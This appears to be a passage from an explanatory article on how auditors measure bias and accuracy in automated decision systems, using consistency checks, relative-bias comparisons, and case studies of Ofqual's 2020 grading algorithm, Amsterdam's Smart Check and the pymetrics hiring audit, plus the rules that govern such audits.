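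They first measured this gap against the employers' decisions, then against corrected labels. To correct the labels, they used a model to estimate how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. They took callbacks away from the younger applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age and gave callbacks to older applicants, until the rates were equal. (The article explains that the older applicants should be those whom age had harmed, but its printed algorithm picks those with the smallest estimated harm, which may be a misprint.)

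| How the researchers prepared the training data | Gap measured against employers' decisions | Gap measured against corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted rejected older applicants | −3.1 points | +4.2 points |
| Corrected the labels | – | +1.7 points |

Measured against the employers' decisions, the common method had overcorrected and the software now favoured older applicants, but measured against the corrected labels, it still favoured younger ones. A second type of software, a neural network, had a gap of 9.5 points after the same treatment. Few labels had to change to reverse the direction of the measured bias, as equalising the callback rates in the full dataset means changing about 410 labels in each group, or 2% of the total.

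The experiment shows how many labels to change but not which ones, and the result can depend on that choice. Sariola and colleagues give an example in which software approves 30 of 100 younger applicants whom employers rejected and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 points in the false positive rate. They then change the labels of 20 younger applicants from callback to rejection and of 20 older applicants from rejection to callback. If the software approved 15 of the 20 in each group, the false positive rates become 45 of 120 and 5 of 80, and the gap grows to 31 points. If it rejected all 40, the rates become 30 of 120 and 20 of 80, which are both 25%, and the gap disappears. The corrected labels are therefore good evidence that the employers' decisions are a misleading benchmark, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the software's bias. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they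 have no record of which applicants really deserved a callback.

### Looking for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, extended this kind of test to systems whose answers people may be unable to judge. The auditor starts with a rule that correct answers must obey, then looks for answers that break it. For example, Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup cannot be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage. If a system gives a higher probability for winning, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

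Chess programs are a good test case because they play far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating the board doesn't change who will win, so even a beginner can tell that the evaluation should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The program's evaluations were usually close to consistent, but a few contained serious mistakes, which could be found without a human expert.

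They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a now-obsolete language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data. They then altered each defendant's criminal record and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a defendant bail but granted it when the same defendant's record was worse. An auditor can recognise this as a mistake without trusting judges' decisions or arrest records.

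Failing to find a contradiction does not prove that none exists. In chess, for example, a search designed to find large contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

Newer models still give inconsistent probability estimates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a candidate who is not a Democrat a 55% chance. In English-language tests for *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But on "dose-response" questions, where changing a quantity should move the estimate in a known direction, their estimates moved the wrong way 29% to 33% of the time.

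Contradictions can also give some indication of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters on ten rules of probability and compared the results with what later happened. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was above 0.9 for some rules. An auditor could therefore use consistency as an early clue to the quality of forecasts about events years away.

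Consistency becomes a less useful clue once developers optimise for it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to obey certain rules, the forecasts did not become more accurate or obey other rules any better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.1 removed the contradictions between a set of forecasts, but the revised forecasts were about 4% worse on the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Training can also improve consistency in one respect and damage it in another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced one measure of its contradictions by 15% overall, but increased contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the opposite event by 46%.

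A rule that is always wrong in the same way can pass every one of these checks. Suppose a benefit is open to anyone who earns less than $2,000 a month, but a programmer typed $1,500 as the limit. The software gives the same answer for the same file, ignores the claimant's name, and never changes a refusal to a grant when the claimant's income is higher. It also wrongly refuses everyone who earns between $1,500 and $2,000. If more people in group B have incomes in that range, group B suffers more wrongful refusals, and the consistency checks don't detect the problem.

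### Comparing two sets of decisions

An auditor can also ask whether one decider favours a group more than another decider does. *Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2026) proposes taking the difference between two deciders' ratings of each person and checking whether it depends on the person's group. In the paper's example, one recruiter rates women one point higher than a second recruiter does, and rates men two points lower. Relative to the second recruiter, the first favours women by three points. The first may be biased towards women, the second towards men, or both may be biased.

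Yu and colleagues applied this to PhD admissions at an American university, where five committee members rated each applicant separately before agreeing on a joint rating. In 2022, when there were 148 applicants, one member rated those with American degrees lower, relative to other applicants, than the committee did in its joint ratings. The same member did so again in 2023. Another member favoured applicants with American degrees more than each of the other four did, but did not differ significantly from the joint ratings.

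Yu and colleagues suggest that the first member could have received a warning. They treat the committee's joint ratings as reliable because the ratings were similar in both years. But four of the five members served in both years and could have kept the same bias. Yu and colleagues also suggest that the member who favoured American degrees may have persuaded the others in 2022. If so, the joint ratings may have been biased, and the member who disagreed with them may have been right.

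Two officials have often never decided the same cases, so Yu and colleagues train a model on one official's decisions and compare its predictions with both officials' decisions. If the model overrates women by half a point relative to the first official and by two points relative to the second, the difference of 1.5 points estimates how much more generously the first official treats women. Subtracting the two errors corrects for bias that the model itself added. In tests on ratings of faces, the method missed 7.5% of the relative biases and raised a false alarm in 9.5% of the comparisons where there was no relative bias. Comparing each rater's group averages raised no false alarms but missed 64% of the biases.

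### Asking which of two cases is stronger

People often find it easier to compare two cases than to judge one alone. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to test for equalized odds. People say which claim in each pair is more deserving, and the auditor checks how often the system grants the stronger claim and refuses the weaker one.

For a randomly chosen pair with one deserving and one undeserving claim:

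chance that the system gets both right = true positive rate in the deserving claimant's group × (1 − false positive rate in the undeserving claimant's group)

Suppose the system grants 80% of deserving claims in both groups, but grants 40% of undeserving claims in group A and 50% in group B. When the undeserving claim comes from group A, the system gets both right in 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of pairs. When it comes from group B, the figure is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Xi and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, a system satisfies equalized odds if the result is the same for all four combinations of groups. (The proof needs an exception for systems that get every deserving claim or every undeserving claim wrong, since the result is then always zero.)

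If half the claims are deserving, half of all random pairs contain two deserving or two undeserving claims, which makes them useless for the test. The auditor therefore needs about twice as many pairs as individual labels.

The method still relies on people's answers, though to a different question. An official who thinks less of group B will often pick the wrong claim when comparing one from group A with one from group B. Using only pairs from the same group does not solve the problem, because the scores can then hide a violation of equalized odds. For example, a system might grant 80% of deserving claims and refuse 60% of undeserving ones in group A, but grant 60% and refuse 80% in group B. It would score 48% in both groups and still violate equalized odds. Xi and colleagues derived their comparisons from existing records, such as whether a defendant reoffended, so their experiments do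 not show how well people would make them.

### What equal selection rates assume

Measures of selection rates, including the four-fifths rule, do not use human judgements of individual cases, so a system can pass without using any information about the cases. If an office receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups and tosses a coin for each claim, it will grant about 500 in each group. If half the claims in each group are deserving, it will wrongly refuse about 250 and wrongly grant about 250 in each group. Coin tossing also satisfies equalized odds, even when measured against a perfect benchmark, because it grants about half of the deserving and half of the undeserving claims in both groups. Auditors who compare groups must therefore check accuracy separately. They could detect the coin tossing without any labels by submitting the same files twice, since about half the decisions would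 change.

Unequal selection rates are evidence of mistakes only if the same share of each group deserves a "yes". *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, 2021) describes two "worldviews". Under the first, "what you see is what you get", the recorded facts accurately reflect what matters for the decision, so a lower selection rate may be correct for a group with weaker records. Under the second, "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in what matters, so a difference in their records must come from the way people were measured or from disadvantages they faced earlier.

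An office's decisions alone cannot show which worldview is right. Outside evidence sometimes can, and it need not cover every case. For example, a benefit office could investigate a random sample of claims to estimate what share of each group's claimants is entitled to the benefit. If the shares differed, equal grant rates would be the wrong target. Estimating how many people in each group deserve a "yes" is much harder for a decision such as hiring. Some people also support equal rates to make up for past disadvantage. That is a moral argument for a particular result, and it does not depend on the groups' records being wrong.

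The résumé experiment could treat equal callback rates as correct because the researchers had made the age groups equally qualified. Sariola and colleagues later removed this balance to imitate ordinary hiring data. They dropped applicants until, in the most extreme version, 90% of the younger group and 10% of the older group spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. They still corrected the labels until both groups had equal callback rates. The neural network had a gap of 11 points in favour of older applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, but 27 points in favour of younger ones when measured against the corrected labels. The second figure assumes that both groups should receive callbacks at the same rate, even though far more of the younger applicants have a skill that employers value. Whether that is fair depends on whether the jobs require Spanish, which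 cannot be determined from the callback records.

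## What happened when systems were audited in use

Researchers can choose a setting with records suited to their question, but a regulator that has to issue grades in August, or a company with software to sell, must audit the system it has with whatever records it can get. The results of audits in England, Amsterdam and the United States depended heavily on the choice of benchmark.

### Exam grades in England

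In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The main ones were GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and universities use to select students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

Ofqual distrusted the grades but not the rankings. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level results at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so equally able pupils could have received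 different grades. But research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their results, so Ofqual kept the rankings and used an algorithm to decide how many of each grade a school would get:

1. Start with the grades that the school's pupils achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. Adjust them if this year's pupils did better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had.
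3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If the first two steps predicted two A*s and five As, the top two pupils in the ranking got A*s and the next five got As, whatever grades their teachers had proposed. For small groups, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide to a class of six.

Nobody had exam results for 2020, so the benchmark was the grades that pupils had achieved in 2019. Ofqual tried 11 versions of the algorithm, predicted the 2019 grades from earlier years, and counted how often the prediction was exactly right. These are some of the results for the version it chose:

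| Subject | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| A-level history | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| A-level mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| A-level French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| A-level Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |
| GCSE English language | 74.5% | 99.3% |
| GCSE music | 39.3% | 82.5% |

The test's serious weakness was that it did not measure how well teachers ranked their pupils. It measured only how well the algorithm predicted the number of each grade in a school. The algorithm needed a ranking of the 2019 pupils, and Ofqual used the order of their actual exam marks instead of a teacher's ranking. Suppose three pupils in a class of ten got As and seven got Bs. If the algorithm predicted those numbers correctly, a ranking by exam marks would give all ten pupils the right grade. A teacher who put the third and fourth pupils in the wrong order would have caused two wrong grades. In other respects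 the test was slightly too harsh. For most GCSEs, for example, Ofqual had less past data for the test than it would have in 2020, which it thought lowered the results by about 1.5 percentage points.

Ofqual took comfort that ordinary exam grades are not perfectly reliable either. Exam boards check their examiners by mixing in answers that senior examiners have already marked. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million marks, almost all from such checks in summer 2017, to estimate how often a pupil would receive the "definitive" grade, meaning the grade the senior examiners' marks would produce. The estimates ranged from 96% in one mathematics qualification to 52% in one that combined English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95% of pupils would get the definitive grade or the one next to it.

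The definitive grade is also an imperfect benchmark. Rhead and colleagues accept that the senior examiner's mark may be wrong and that some answers could deserve more than one mark. The 52% may therefore reflect the difficulty of giving an essay a single correct mark as much as it reflects careless marking.

Ofqual concluded that the algorithm's accuracy was broadly comparable to the consistency of marking, provided that the teachers' rankings were correct. The two ranges overlap, but the comparison varies widely by subject. In mathematics, where marking was most consistent, the algorithm predicted only 60.6% of A-level grades and 73.5% of GCSE grades exactly. In English language and literature it predicted 64.1% of A-level grades, compared with 52% for marking consistency. However, the ranking used in the test came from the same marks as the grades. If an examiner had marked a pupil too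 generously, the pupil moved up in both, so the algorithm reproduced the error and the test counted it as a success.

Ofqual also tested whether predictions were less accurate for schools with more pupils from particular groups. Most effects were tiny. The largest was in GCSE history, where a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals could expect the algorithm to overestimate its share of grades at 4 or above by 1.6 points. The version that Ofqual rejected at this stage was 0.1 to 1.7 points more accurate in all eight subjects for which Ofqual published a comparison, but its errors were generally more closely related to the make-up of the school. These tests could not detect a teacher who ranked girls or Black pupils too low, because they did not use teachers' rankings.

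Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in the 2020 grades with those of the two previous years. It found changes of the usual size and no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Because the benchmark was the gaps in earlier years, the comparison would not detect any unfairness that ordinary exams had always contained.

The algorithm was harsher on poorer pupils when measured against teachers' grades. House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) records the committee's chair pointing out in September 2020 that, at grade C and above, the difference between teachers' grades and moderated grades was 10.42% for pupils from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for those from richer ones. Ofqual's witnesses replied that the final grade was what mattered, and that poorer pupils did better relative to others with moderation than without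 it. Both sides could be right about the figures. Deciding whether the larger reduction was unfair would require knowing whether teachers had been more optimistic about poorer pupils than those pupils' exam results would have justified.

### Why Ofqual withdrew the grades

Schools released the A-level results on 13 August. According to *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* (Research Professional News, 2020), moderation had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, though few by more than one grade. Four days later, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that each pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the moderated one.

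This decision did not follow from any new measurement of accuracy. In his statement, Taylor apologised for the anguish, the loss of public confidence and the burden that appeals placed on schools. He told the House of Commons Education Committee that the fundamental mistake was to think the public would ever accept such grades. He asked MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them miss it in an exam they sat themselves. In 2020 the algorithm and the rankings picked the 200. Each of them could reasonably think of themselves as an A-grade pupil, and so would have a grievance even if the overall number of As were exactly right.

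Brilliant pupils at schools with poor past results had a stronger complaint, because those results could hold down their grades. MPs heard that Ofqual had put the proportion affected at about 0.2%. Private schools gained from the exception for small classes, although Taylor said that moderation had reduced their advantage overall.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that similar models had lost public confidence in all four nations of the UK. The exam regulators had checked their results mostly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades, and had relied on appeals to catch mistakes. According to the review, complaints about grades far below the teacher's prediction were foreseeable, and the checks should have covered such cases. Ofqual had the teachers' grades from June, so it could have listed the largest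 disagreements and looked into them. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had considered extra rules for such anomalies, but its legal advice was that these would involve arbitrary judgements.

Investigating a disagreement would have required other evidence of what the pupil could do. When an MP asked about pupils whose schools refused to reconsider a grade, Taylor answered that there was no independent information for deciding between the pupil's claim and the school's. Ofqual offered exams that autumn, but pupils who thought their grades were too low had the most reason to sit them, so the results could not show how accurate the summer's grades had been for all pupils.

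The algorithm's replacement had been tested even less. Ofqual had warned that nobody could validate an approach that relied more on teachers' grades, because no comparable grades existed for earlier years. Most pupils ended up with their teachers' grades, which Ofqual had set out to correct.

### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, caseworkers chose which welfare applications to investigate more closely before the city paid, and their judgements were suspect. The city developed software called Smart Check, hoping to make this choice more efficient and less biased. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025. Here a "yes" is a decision to flag an application, and a false positive is a flagged application in which investigators find nothing seriously wrong.

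The benchmark was the outcomes of past investigations, which also supplied the training data. Those outcomes are a better benchmark than a record of whom caseworkers had suspected, because investigators look at bank statements and other documents that are not examined in a first reading. But they cover only people the city had investigated, and the investigators, like the caseworkers, were city staff.

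The developers left nationality and gender out of the software's inputs, but their tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality more often than others. They then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap shrank on the old records.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected version on about 1,600 new applications. The bias reappeared in a different direction, with more wrongful flags for Dutch citizens and women. The software was also little better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed attention, and the city abandoned it.

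The pilot was a more demanding test than one on the old records because it used the applications that the software would have handled in practice. A correction that balances error rates among people investigated years ago may not balance them among new applicants, who may differ from them. The pilot could not show whether the investigators were fair. If they were quicker to find fault with one group's paperwork, some wrongful flags in that group would have been recorded as correct.

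### The pymetrics hiring audit

Pymetrics was an American start-up whose software screened job applicants before the interview stage, where human bias has a long history. Applicants played 12 short games based on psychological experiments, and the software compared their play with that of an employer's best staff.

Pymetrics relied on the employer's own performance data to identify those best staff, and a typical model learned from 50 to 100 of them, according to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues. Pymetrics then tested each model under the four-fifths rule on more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their gender and ethnicity. This test compared pass rates between groups, so it did not require knowing which players would make good employees. A model that failed was not supposed to reach an employer.

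In 2020 pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to check whether its software really did this. The money went to the university as a grant, and the researchers received all of it before they delivered their findings. They had access to the code, and they kept their methods secret from the company and the right to publish whatever they found. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, report what they looked for:

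- **Errors in the code.** The software calculated the four-fifths rule correctly for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups.
- **Direct discrimination.** The models did not use gender or ethnicity as inputs.
- **Ways to cheat.** The researchers invented corrupt data of the kind a dishonest employer might supply, such as one employee's games repeated under many names. They could not get a biased model past the test.
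- **Human error.** Nothing in the software stopped a member of staff from releasing an untested model, but a colleague had to review each one against a checklist of more than 100 questions.
- **Missing data.** Some groups skipped more games than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with average values. Better ways of filling them made no important difference to the results.

Pymetrics passed. Four of its employees are co-authors of the academic article, which says that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

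The audit did not test whether the software picked good workers. Wilson and colleagues write that, as computer scientists, they could not judge whether the games measured real abilities or whether those abilities mattered in a job. They had also agreed in advance not to test combined groups, such as Black women, or question the four-fifths rule, which a tool that chose applicants at random would easily have met. They say that whether the games work is an open question, and they urged pymetrics to publish validation results that it had shown them in confidence.

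This omission matters more because of how employers chose the examples. If managers at a company overrate people who resemble themselves, the software learns to select for those people's traits. The four-fifths test can stop that from producing very unequal pass rates, but the model may still be selecting for the wrong traits in every group. Pymetrics tracked the performance of people employers went on to hire, but that check has the selective labels problem, and the Northeastern researchers did not examine it.

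### What the rules require

Pymetrics designed its test around the American *Uniform Guidelines* of 1978, which require more than equal pass rates. An employer who validates a test against job performance must show that the performance measure reflects important parts of the job, and must watch for bias in supervisors' ratings. But this duty to defend the benchmark arises only after a gap in selection rates has appeared, so a tool that screens out such gaps in advance, as pymetrics's does, may never trigger it.

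New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools each year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. If a tool makes a yes-or-no choice, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives a score, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest one, as under the four-fifths rule. The city's rules cover combinations of sex and ethnicity, which the pymetrics audit left out. The rules set no pass mark and do not require auditors to check whether people with high scores do the job better.

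The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They have to declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. They also have to state their assumptions about what their data measure, so a provider that trained its system on officials' past decisions would have to say what it assumes those decisions measure.

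| Rule | What someone has to report | Does anyone have to defend the benchmark? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uniform Guidelines* (US) | selection rates, and evidence of validity if there is an adverse impact | yes, when an employer uses job performance to justify a gap | under threat: a proposal to rescind them had reached the White House by October |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | selection or scoring rates for each group | no, because the audit uses no record of correct decisions | in force |
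| AI Act (EU) | accuracy, and how the provider measured it | partly, through the stated assumptions about the data | requirements for high-risk systems postponed |

The AI Act requires an accuracy figure, but a provider can meet that requirement by reporting how often its system agrees with human decisions. The copying system in the invented benefit office agreed with the officials on every claim, so its provider could declare 100% accuracy. American medical regulators would call that figure "agreement" rather than accuracy, but the Act has no such convention. For most high-risk systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

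Tech Policy Press argues that providers should not be able to define the benchmark, choose the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. It calls for every important audit to name the proxies a system uses, explain why they represent the real goal, and record who chose them. Its example is American software that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

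In England, government policy partly determined the benchmark. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that the law required Ofqual to ensure that grades were valid, kept the same standard from year to year and commanded public confidence. Ministers had also directed that grades should follow a similar pattern to earlier years. Ofqual therefore had to explain how closely its algorithm reproduced the results of ordinary exams, but nobody required it to show that those exams had given individual pupils the right grades.
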